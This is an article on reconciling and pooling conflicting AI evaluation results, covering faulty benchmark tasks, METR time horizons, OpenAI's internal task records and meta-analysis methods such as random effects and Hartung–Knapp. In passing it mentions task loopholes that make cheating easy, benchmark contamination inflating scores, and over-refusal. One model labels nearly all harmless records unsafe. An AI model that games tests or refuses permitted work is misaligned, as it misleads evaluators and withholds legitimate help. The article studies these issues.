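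These faults push scores in opposite directions. The audit found bad tests in at least 16% of the benchmark's problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly but failed all the bad tests would score at most 84%. Seeing a problem in training can raise a model's score without any gain in skill. Both effects vary in size between models, so adding a few points to the error bar would not correct for them.

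The 59.4% figure does not estimate the fault rate in the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail. Choosing this way helps find tests that are too strict, but it would miss many that are too lenient, since models pass those.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, needed a larger repair. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier had 50 problems at launch in July 2025 and has 43 in the corrected version. Scores from before and after the update come from different sources, even though the benchmark kept its name. An evaluator who still has a model's old answers can grade them against the corrected version, which separates the effect of the repair from any improvement in later models.

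METR also had to fix its own task suite. When it updated TH1 to TH1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because a task had a confusing description, a scoring error or a loophole that made cheating easy.

A few faulty tasks barely change the estimated task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but they can ruin an estimate of the length at which it almost always succeeds. METR explains in its note on how to read its time horizons that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks capped every model's score at 98%, the estimated 99% horizon would be zero for all of them.

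### Different skills

Two sound tests can disagree because they require different skills. METR's July 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on scientific questions, competition mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer use, meaning tasks that involve operating websites and desktop programs.

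For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR had to assume the slope β of the success curve, and it used 0.6, the average from its own suite. The assumption matters most when the score is far from 50%. Suppose every task takes a person ten minutes and a model solves 20% of them. The horizon is then

h = 10 × 2^(log(0.2/0.8)/β) minutes,

or about 2 minutes if β is 0.6. It is 24 seconds if β is 0.3 and about 4.5 minutes if β is 1.2. The human times also came from different methods. For OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations, while for mock AIME, a mathematics test, it estimated how long students should spend on each question. METR describes each individual result as fairly noisy. Even so, errors of this kind would have to be very large, and all in one direction, to produce a 40-fold gap.

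The missing skill is harder to identify. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that the tools are poor and that a better harness might close much of the gap. But horizons were also short on WebArena, a set of web tasks in which the model can read the page's underlying structure, and METR doubts that clicking explains the short horizons there.

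Whatever the cause of the disagreement, averaging the two measurements would hide the difference between them. The geometric mean of a 100-minute horizon and a 2-minute one is about 14 minutes, which is a bad prediction for both kinds of work. A fixed conversion factor doesn't work across all domains either, because horizons grow at different rates. The horizon doubled about every three months on mock AIME and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

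A time horizon is meaningful only on benchmarks where tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models, which means that doubling a task's length multiplied their odds of failure by less than 1.28. One model answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a video's length only weakly predicts the difficulty of a question about it. METR suggests that a plain percentage may be more informative in such cases.

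### Tests against real work

OpenAI's records of its own research differ from a benchmark in almost every way considered so far. OpenAI reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Each month's tasks were whatever the researchers handed over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) says OpenAI warned that changes in what the researchers chose to delegate might explain part of the rise.

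A change in the mix of delegated work could raise the overall success rate considerably even if the agents didn't improve. If researchers delegated only the monitoring of training runs, which succeeds 79% of the time, and code for serving models, which succeeds 25% of the time, the overall rate would depend on the share of each. It would rise from 30% to 47% if monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the total. An analyst can remove this effect by calculating every month's rate with the same mix of work. That requires monthly figures for each kind of work, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for August to October combined: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Fixing the mix also wouldn't correct for researchers learning to pick easier tasks within each kind.

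In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam bases his case against the benchmark charts on horizons at 80% reliability. He puts these at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI on real tasks, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The horizons implied by benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and he says the gap has been growing.

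Several known differences contribute to those ratios. The benchmark side of the comparison is extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. The conversion uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. For OpenAI, this gives a horizon of about nine hours. The longest 80% horizon that Naam shows on METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Newer models may well have longer horizons, but if the conversion is off by ten index points, the ratio changes by a factor of four.

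The human times may differ too. METR times skilled professionals who often lack experience with the particular problem, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own specialists, this difference alone could reduce the ratio from 33 to about 3. Naam correctly replies that the gaps are larger than tenfold, but a tenfold difference in human times would leave much less to explain than the ratio he reports.

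His conclusion about growth depends on the choice of 80%. A rough calculation with OpenAI's figures shows why. Put the two groups of tasks at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% reliability | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
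| At 80% reliability | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months and the 80% horizon about every 19 months. The curve became flatter, with β falling from 0.69 to 0.46, because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. These numbers are uncertain because each curve rests on two points with no error bars, the mix of tasks may have changed, and the 80% values apply to tasks far shorter than those used in the calculation. METR warns of a related problem with its own curves, which have only two parameters, so better performance on very long tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon. The data support Naam's argument most strongly for work that needs high reliability, and give weaker support to the claim that real work is falling further behind the benchmarks at every level of reliability.

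METR's explanation of time horizons gives reasons why a measured horizon may not match performance on real work. Some jobs need success rates above 98%, so people can't safely delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon. Nor is the horizon the length of time a model can work alone. METR's tasks are well defined and require little knowledge of an existing project. Companies can also train models on automatically graded tasks, which tends to improve test results more than performance on similar real work. In its cross-domain study, METR said it expected all benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, but it did not know by how much.

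Part of the gap also appears in METR's own evaluations when the tasks require judgment. In the November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

An evaluator should therefore report OpenAI's records and METR's horizons side by side. Converting one into the other would require testing the same models on both, with human times measured in the same way. A pooled interval from 16 minutes to nine hours would be too wide to help anyone decide which tasks to delegate, and it would treat several known differences as if they were due to chance.

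### When both tests are sound

Two tests can disagree without either being bad. Wang and colleagues ran four tests of AI agents' safety with the official code and scoring programs. Three of the tests covered the same 18 models but ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last on the harmless records in R-Judge, recognizing 4% of them as harmless.

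Both results can be true. The model completed little of the harmful work in AgentHarm and called nearly every record in R-Judge unsafe. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusal from inability, so a model that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that declines. A developer choosing a model to carry out tasks would care more about AgentHarm, and one choosing a model to review other agents' records would care more about R-Judge. Wang and colleagues argue that a score's validity depends on how it is used. They object to using one of these scores in place of another, or treating any one of them as the measure of an agent's safety.

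The study also shows the risk of explaining a disagreement too soon. With seven models, the researchers found a rank correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. They interpreted this as a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model samples from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model result is also uncertain, because leaving out one developer's models could move it to −0.22 or +0.39.

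Tests that measure similar behavior should agree better, and there is some evidence that they do. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The strength of the agreement is very uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

### Deciding whether two sources share a target quantity

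Comparing how two sources rank the same models is a quick check on whether they measure the same thing. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 benchmarks in three fields, using 11 models and Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A benchmark's average τ with the others in its field ranged from 0.52 to 0.79. Ignoring ties, this means that each benchmark agreed with the others on an average of about 76% to 90% of pairs.

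That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a much larger model will often win even on tests of quite different skills. A low τ can also be due to chance when a test is short, and the lowest average was for AIME 2024, a competition exam with few questions. Comparing rankings also can't detect a constant shift, because two harnesses can order the models identically and still give scores 30 points apart. The check is most useful with many models of similar strength, and it needs to come after a direct comparison of how the tests work.

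A practical order is as follows.

1. For each source, write down the model version, harness, tasks, scoring rule and level of reliability, along with how the testers obtained any human times and whether the tasks are public. Every difference is a possible cause of the gap.
2. Repair or remove faulty tasks, then score the stored answers from both sources under one rule.
3. Change each remaining condition separately and rerun the same tasks, comparing the results task by task. If a condition shifts all models by about the same amount, correct for it. If the shift varies between models, or if users care about both conditions, report two figures.
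4. Compare the sources on as many models as possible. If they share a target, they should put models of similar strength in much the same order, apart from sampling error, and any gap should be fairly steady from model to model.
5. Try to write one sentence that accurately describes what both scores estimate. For the two programming tests it could be "the success rate on new programming questions of this kind, with permission to run code". If no such sentence exists, keep the scores apart. If one does, pool them and let the gap that remains widen the interval.

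## Pooling sources that disagree beyond chance

Suppose three sources put one model's 50% time horizon at 2, 4 and 11.3 hours. All three estimate the same quantity, and the evaluator has corrected for every difference whose effect could be measured. Nobody can explain the remaining gap, but the published interval has to allow for it.

Horizons are easier to pool as logarithms, because their errors tend to be multiplicative. In base 2, adding 1 doubles the horizon, and these invented estimates become 1.0, 2.0 and 3.5. Let each have a standard error of 0.4, or a factor of about 1.3. Averaging the logarithms gives 4.5 hours, while averaging the hours gives 5.8. The scale also matters because the usual pooling formulas assume that the sources' true values are normally distributed, which may be true on one scale and false on another. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple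 studies* examines this problem for medical prediction models.

### Measuring the disagreement

The standard way to combine estimates weights each one by its precision. If source i has estimate yᵢ and standard error sᵢ, its weight is wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², and

ȳ = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with standard error 1/√Σwᵢ.

The three weights are equal, so ȳ is the plain average, 2.17, or about 4.5 hours. Its standard error is 0.23, which gives a 95% interval of ±0.45, or 3.3 to 6.1 hours. This interval assumes that sampling error is the only reason the sources differ.

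Cochran's Q tests that assumption. It adds up the squared distances from the mean, each measured in standard errors:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

The three sources contribute 8.5, 0.2 and 11.1, for a total of 19.8. If sampling error were the only cause, Q would average k − 1, where k is the number of sources. That is 2 here, the test's "degrees of freedom", and chance alone would produce a Q of 19.8 or more about once in 20,000 sets of three. A companion figure, I², estimates the share of the variation that sampling error does not explain:

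I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 17.8 / 19.8 = 90%.

I² depends on both how far apart the sources are and how much data each one has, though readers often take it for the size of the disagreement alone. If each source had four times as many tasks and the same estimate, the standard errors would halve and I² would rise to 97%, although the sources would be no further apart. If the standard errors were 1.0, I² would be 37% and Q would be 3.2, a value that chance alone would exceed about a fifth of the time. *Prediction intervals reporting in orthodontic meta-analyses* warns that I² is especially misleading when there are only a few studies. A small Q from three sources is also weak evidence that they agree, because the test can miss large differences.

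Published AI results can fail this test by a wide margin. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) pooled 20 studies of sentiment analysis, in which a program judges the feeling a text expresses. The average accuracy was 80%, with a 95% interval from 75% to 85%, and Q was 518,042. Large test sets probably explain much of that value, because they make standard errors so small that even small differences in accuracy equal many standard errors. The analysis attributed about 71% of the variation to differences between studies and about 29% to differences between results within a study, leaving almost none for sampling error.

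### Two ways to widen the interval

The simpler remedy multiplies every standard error by a scale factor large enough to make the disagreement look ordinary:

S = √(Q/(k − 1)).

The physicist Raymond Birge introduced this ratio in 1932. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Particle Data Group, which publishes averages of measured particle properties, uses it routinely. The reasoning is that at least one source has understated its error but nobody knows which, so the analyst assumes that all have done so in the same proportion. In the example, S is 3.15, the standard error of the mean rises from 0.23 to 0.73, and the 95% interval becomes ±1.42, or 1.7 to 12 hours. For two equally precise sources, the method gives a standard error of half the gap between them, so the two programming tests, 15 points apart, produced a standard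 error of 7.5 points.

The other remedy, the random-effects model, adds a term for the differences between sources:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ.

Here μ is the average over all sources of this kind, uᵢ is how far source i's true value lies from that average, and eᵢ is its sampling error. The variance of the u values is the between-source variance, τ². DerSimonian and Laird's method, which is the most common in medicine, estimates it from the amount by which Q exceeds its expected value:

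τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ).

If the result is negative, the analyst sets it to zero. Here it is 17.8/12.5, or 1.42, so τ is 1.19 and a typical source's true horizon differs from the average by a factor of about 2.3. The analyst then repeats the weighted average with weights of 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). The new standard error is √((0.16 + 1.42)/3), or 0.73, and the interval is again ±1.42. (τ² is also 1.42 by coincidence.) Adding tasks to these three sources would barely help, because even unlimited tasks would only reduce the standard error to 0.69.

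The two remedies give the same interval only because the three standard errors are equal. Suppose the 11.3-hour source is much larger than the others and has a standard error of 0.1. The scale factor doesn't change the relative weights, so this source gets 89% of the weight. The pooled horizon is 9.7 hours, with an interval from 5.2 to 18. Random-effects weights also account for the differences between sources, which are larger than the sampling errors, so the weights are almost equal. The pooled horizon is 4.6 hours, with an interval from 1.5 to 14.

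Random effects usually suit AI tests better than the scale-factor model. A benchmark with 10,000 questions has a small standard error, but having more questions doesn't bring its format or subject matter closer to what the evaluator wants to measure. Simulations in *Bayesian model selection* (2021) also suggest that random effects are the safer choice when the analyst doesn't know which model is right. The random-effects model still estimated the overall mean well when the true errors were proportional to the reported ones. When the random-effects model was correct, the scale-factor model's intervals contained the true mean far less often than they should have.

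### Why three sources are too few for the normal formula

Both calculations of ±1.42 multiply the standard error by 1.96, as if the spread between sources were known. Three sources are too few to estimate it precisely. In the example, a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 0.5 to 7.9, so the typical difference between a source and the average could be anywhere from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 240. When most of the variation lies between sources, an interval of ±1.96 standard errors based on three sources contains the true average only about 81% of the time.

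The Hartung–Knapp method makes two changes. It re-estimates the variance of the pooled mean from the scatter of the sources, using the random-effects weights w*:

variance = [Σwᵢ\*(yᵢ − μ̂)² / (k − 1)] / Σwᵢ\*.

It also replaces 1.96 with a multiplier from the t-distribution, whose heavier tails allow for a poorly estimated spread. With k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 4.30. The bracket equals 1 in the example, so the standard error is still 0.73 and the interval is ±3.13, or 31 minutes to 39 hours. A fourth source would reduce the multiplier to 3.18.

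IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis*, found that the method performed considerably better than DerSimonian and Laird's for studies of different sizes. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 tutorial, recommends Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman as the primary method, especially when the studies' true results differ. DerSimonian and Laird's method tends to underestimate τ² when studies are few or differ substantially. Van Aert and Jackson (2019), in *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, showed that the Hartung-Knapp method gives the same results as a simple weighted regression. It therefore still works when the variances are all wrong by the same factor, unlike the normal formula.

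The method gives too narrow an interval when the sources happen to agree closely. If the three estimates were 2.00, 2.05 and 2.10, with the same standard errors of 0.4, the bracket would be 0.016 and the interval ±0.12, although sampling error alone gives ±0.45. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a modified version that doesn't let the bracket fall below 1, which would give ±0.99. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, accept the method as a suitable replacement for the conventional one but advise analysts to show the conventional result beside it. With three sources, a reader who sees ±1.42 next to ±3.13 can tell how much of the width comes from not knowing τ.

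### Predicting another source

All the intervals so far describe μ, the average over sources. A company about to test the model on its own suite wants to know what that suite will show, and its true value will differ from μ too. The prediction interval adds that variation:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of the pooled mean.

With a multiplier of 4.30, this is ±6.0, or about four minutes to 290 hours. This interval is for the new source's true value, the horizon it would report with unlimited tasks. An interval for the value the company will actually measure must also include the new test's sampling variance under the square root. If the new test also has a standard error of 0.4, that interval is ±6.3.

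Many textbooks use k − 2 degrees of freedom here. With three sources, that leaves one degree of freedom, so the multiplier rises to 12.7 and the interval runs from under a tenth of a second to more than a century. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* derives the formula and describes the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom as an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in τ². There is no strong reason to prefer it with three sources, and with 20 the two versions hardly differ.

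*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* defines the 95% in a prediction interval as its average coverage over repetitions of the whole exercise. With three sources, a single interval can be narrow and have poor coverage because the sources happen to lie close together, or it can contain almost anything because they lie far apart. You can't tell which has happened from one set of three sources.

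### Putting a prior on τ

An interval from four minutes to 290 hours allows for values of τ that an experienced evaluator would dismiss. A Bayesian analysis can use a prior on τ to give those values little weight. It then averages the intervals for μ over the remaining plausible values of τ.

Two priors show how much this choice matters. A half-normal distribution with a scale of 1 gives only a 5% chance that τ exceeds 2, which would mean that sources typically differ from their average by more than a factor of four. A half-Cauchy distribution with a median of 1 gives a 30% chance. Merkatas and colleagues use half-Cauchy priors in their model. The Bayesian rows below come from numerical integration with a flat prior on μ.

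| Method | Average over sources | True value of a new source |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the disagreement | 3.3 to 6.1 hours | 3.3 to 6.1 hours |
| Random effects, normal multiplier | 1.7 to 12 hours | 40 minutes to 30 hours |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior | 1.5 to 13 hours | 34 minutes to 36 hours |
| Bayesian, half-Cauchy prior | 1 to 20 hours | 14 minutes to 84 hours |
| Hartung–Knapp, k − 1 degrees of freedom | 31 minutes to 39 hours | 4 minutes to 290 hours |

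A prior that treats every order of magnitude of the total spread as equally likely reproduces the Hartung–Knapp interval almost exactly. Using this non-Bayesian method is therefore very close to assuming near-total ignorance about τ, and evaluators usually know more than that. If the same kinds of sources have measured earlier models, the spread in those results is a sensible basis for the prior. Without such records, the half-Cauchy interval is easier to defend than the half-normal one, because the half-Cauchy prior gives more probability to large values of τ. In either case the evaluator should publish the prior, since it accounts for the difference between an upper limit of 13 hours and one of 20.

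### The gravitational constant

For decades, physicists have published error bars for quantities whose measurements disagree beyond chance. One example is the gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of gravity and which laboratories measure from the tiny pull between metal weights. In 1987, CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, gave G an uncertainty of 128 parts per million. Several new measurements then fell many standard deviations outside those limits. CODATA raised the uncertainty to 1,500 parts per million, about 12 times the 1987 figure, as Physics Today's *Our Knowledge of G Gets Worse, Then Better* (2000) reported.

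Measurements of G continued to disagree. Merkatas and colleagues analyzed 16 of them and found a Q of 198 on 15 degrees of freedom, which gives a scale factor of 3.6. They call the missing error "dark uncertainty" because it becomes visible only when someone compares independent results. CODATA uses a stricter rule, choosing a factor large enough to bring every measurement within two enlarged standard errors of the mean. For these data the factor is 3.9, which CODATA also uses for its current value of G, 6.67430 ± 0.00015 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², ± one standard error). Merkatas and colleagues object that the rule is too strict. Even among 16 measurements that differ only by chance, the probability that at least one lies more than two standard errors from the mean is 53%.

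They also show that the choice between the two remedies matters in practice:

| Method | G | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Scale factor of 3.5, by maximum likelihood | 6.67429 | 0.00013 |
| CODATA's rule, factor of 3.9 | 6.67429 | 0.00015 |
| Random effects with Hartung–Knapp | 6.67399 | 0.00025 |
| Separate extra variances for different measurements | 6.67408 | 0.00024 |

Random effects nearly double the standard error and move the estimate by twice CODATA's standard error. With a scale factor, the few measurements with very small reported errors largely determine the estimate, and four of the 16 contribute almost nothing. The last row shows Merkatas and colleagues' own model, which sorts the measurements probabilistically into groups and gives each group its own τ. It reduces the weight of measurements near the consensus less than that of measurements far from it. An evaluator with 16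 benchmarks might consider this model, but three benchmarks provide too little information to identify the outlier.

More recent work still gives some support to a scale factor. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (2026) compared four error models for the G data and gave the most weight to proportional scaling, though that weight was only 0.58. The errors still needed to be about three times as large when one of the most discrepant results was left out. The paper cautions that a good fit doesn't establish that laboratory errors are multiplicative. CODATA has also enlarged the uncertainties of some data on the fine-structure constant by a factor of 2.5, according to a document from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures.

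In April 2026 NIST published the result of a ten-year repeat of a French experiment that had given a high value for G. The repeat gave 6.67387, which is 0.0235% less than the original. Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* reports that the team also found effects nobody had accounted for, including air pressure. The new value is almost three of CODATA's standard errors below the recommended one, but it is well inside the 95% prediction interval calculated from the random-effects row, which runs from about 6.6727 to 6.6753. CODATA's error bar describes the best combined value, which is what most users of G need, and isn't meant to predict the result of the next experiment.

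The precedent supports openly enlarging error bars when good measurements conflict, but it is less helpful for interpreting the pooled value. As far as anyone knows, G has one true value, so the experiments must disagree because of mistakes or missing error terms. Three AI test suites, however, can disagree because a model really does have different horizons on them.

### When the sources are not independent

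Every formula above assumes that the sources are independent. But AI benchmarks often share tasks, human timings, graders or training data, and an error that all sources share doesn't show up in their disagreement.

For example, suppose the three sources took their human working times from the same group of people. ErnestScribbler's calculation suggested that an error in such times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 units on a base-2 log scale. If we treat that as the standard error of a shared shift, the random-effects interval grows from ±1.42 to ±2.75. Q stays at 19.8 because a shared shift doesn't change the distances between the estimates. The shared error would be just as large if the sources agreed perfectly and Q were zero.

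Sources can agree for reasons unrelated to the capability being measured. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that two of them gave more similar results if both used a language model as the judge than if both were said to measure the same concept. The finding held when the researchers replaced the judge with another model. Three benchmarks that use such judges might therefore agree partly because of their grading method, and pooling them would produce an interval that is too narrow.

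When two sources overlap heavily, a cautious analyst can merge them before pooling. If the 4-hour and 11.3-hour estimates came from one task suite run in two harnesses, they would average 2.75 in log2 hours, and the pooled horizon would fall from 4.5 hours to 3.7. With only two independent sources left, the Hartung–Knapp multiplier is 12.7, and the interval would run from about six seconds to most of a year. That is too wide to be a useful finding about the model, but it shows that most of the apparent information in the original interval came from counting the suite twice.

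Shared training targets are harder to detect. Developers may train on problems that resemble several public benchmarks, which raises all those scores together. A comparison with private tests can reveal the shift. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes this comparison using tests generated from research articles. To check that random choices in building the tests did not distort the scores, the paper generated one set 32 times and tested a small Llama model on each version. The scores had a standard deviation of less than one point, so a gap of several points between public and private tests would need another explanation. Training on the benchmark could explain it, but the private tests may also measure a different skill.

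### Scores that developers choose to publish

Random effects also assume that the available sources are a fair sample of the possible ones. But developers choose which benchmarks to report and which harness to use, and they have an interest in high scores. If a developer tried three test set-ups that varied as much as the sources in the example and published only the best result, the published horizon would typically be about twice the average. An analyst who saw only that result would have nothing to compare it with, and pooling such results from several developers would not help, since each would be too high for the same reason.

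The NIST physicists guarded against a similar problem. A colleague of Stephan Schlamminger, the lead researcher, subtracted a secret number from the weights of some of the masses so that Schlamminger could not steer the answer towards the French value. Schlamminger opened the envelope containing the number only when he presented the work. An AI evaluator can get some of this protection by naming the benchmarks, harness and scoring rule before running the model, and publishing every result. For scores already published, it is safer to pool those from outside testers who ran every model on a fixed list of benchmarks.

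### What the average refers to

The random-effects mean, μ, is an average over a population of sources, which the analyst has to define, for example as "software task suites with professionally timed tasks". If the three sources were included only because they had published a figure, that population is undefined, and adding more sources will make the estimate of μ more precise without making it more meaningful.

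Medical statisticians face a milder form of this problem. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* uses random effects to pool measurements of how well a model ranks patients by risk in different clusters. The pooled figure has a clear use because the clusters come from a known patient population, and the prediction interval indicates how the model will perform in a new cluster. A company choosing an AI system can interpret a pooled horizon the same way only if its own work resembles another test suite from the same population as those pooled.

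Sometimes a pooled average is meaningless. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that models that did better on refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model declines harmful requests, tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones (mean correlation −0.42). A pooled "safety" score would put a model that refuses everything close to one that refuses nothing, and a wider error bar would not distinguish them. Latent-ability models, which estimate a hidden ability from many benchmarks, can handle differences in difficulty but still need the benchmarks to have something in common.

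### Showing the full range instead

Because pooling requires so many assumptions, an evaluator might prefer to report only that the three sources range from 2 to 11.3 hours. Readers understand a range immediately. It doesn't require τ, a prior or a normal distribution, and it doesn't suggest that the answer is 4.5 hours when no source's estimate is within 10% of that. When sources may be measuring different things, a range is less misleading than a pooled mean with a narrow interval.

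The range still has a statistical meaning, even if the evaluator doesn't state it. If a fourth source comes from the same population as the other three, its true value is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth, so it has only a 50% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the other three true values. With k existing sources, the chance is (k − 1)/(k + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses*, from a study of human flourishing in 22 countries, applies this rule after correcting the values for sampling error. With 22 countries, the smallest and largest values form a prediction interval of about 91%. A 95% interval would require 39 sources.

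A reader who takes "2 to 11.3 hours" as a near-certain bound is badly mistaken. The range is only slightly better as an interval for the population median, since three draws contain the median between them 75% of the time. It also leaves out each source's own error. Extending the ends by their 95% margins gives 1.2 to 19.5 hours. Ranges also grow as sources are added, even when knowledge improves. Ten draws from a normal distribution span on average 1.8 times as much as three, so ranges based on different numbers of sources are not comparable.

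*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* adds that refusing to pool does not remove the differences between studies. Someone still has to draw a conclusion from the conflicting results, and doing so in words can be just as hard and more subjective. A safety team shown "2 to 11.3 hours" has to decide whether to prepare for a model with a 12-hour horizon, and each member may privately average the results with different weights.

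With only three sources, the evaluator should always show all three estimates with their own error bars. If readers need a combined figure, the evaluator can give 4.5 hours with the Hartung–Knapp interval, or a Bayesian interval with its prior stated on the same page. If readers plan to use the model on work that none of the sources covers, they need the prediction interval, which is so wide that they have good reason to test the model on that work before relying on it. The normal interval of 1.7 to 12 hours is the most likely to mislead, because it looks like a reasonable allowance for disagreement but has much less than 95% coverage.

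## Placing many benchmarks on one capability scale

The pooling formulas need estimates in a common unit, such as the logarithm of a time horizon. Most benchmarks give only a percentage, and 60% on a hard test may take more ability than 80% on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together, on one scale. Epoch AI, where three of the five authors work, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents the index as a way to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, and to keep measuring progress after individual benchmarks have become too easy.

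### The joint model

The formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the time-horizon formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A benchmark has a steep slope when its questions are all about equally hard, because the score then climbs from low to high over a narrow range of capability.

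The input is a table of overall scores, not answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. They dropped any model with three or fewer scores. Epoch ran some of the benchmarks itself in a consistent set-up, but outside results often came from different harnesses for different models. When a model had several results under different settings, they kept the highest. A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute.

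The scores alone don't determine the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, since C − D doesn't change, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI uses different conventions and puts GPT-5 at 150. A model's number has no meaning by itself, but the distance between two models can be compared with the distance between two others on the same scale. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

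### Two tests and four models

Rearranging the formula gives the capability that a single score implies:

C = D + log(score/(1 − score))/α.

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2, and nobody knows how hard a newer test is. Models P and Q take both. On the easy test they score 80% and 90%, which implies capabilities of 2.2 and 2.6. On the newer test they score 23% and 60%. The logarithm of the odds rises by 1.6 from P to Q, over 0.4 units of capability, so the newer test has a slope of about 4. With that slope, Q's score of 60% puts its capability 0.1 units above the test's difficulty, which must be about 2.5.

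| Model | Easy test | Hard test | C from easy test | C from hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 23% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Q | 90% | 60% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| R | not taken | 40% | – | 2.4 |
| S | 80% | 60% | 2.2 | 2.6 |

P's two scores are consistent even though they are 57 points apart. R took only the hard test, but its capability falls between those of P and Q, so we can predict that it would score about 86% on the easy test. We can make this comparison because P and Q took both tests. If no model had, an analyst could add the same number to the hard test's difficulty and R's capability without changing any predicted score.

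Linking the tests adds its own error. If P had scored 28% on the hard test instead of 23%, R's estimated capability would fall by 0.04 units, but the estimate for a model scoring 95% would rise by 0.12. The calibration is weakest beyond the range of the models that link the tests. This affects the hardest new benchmarks, since few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

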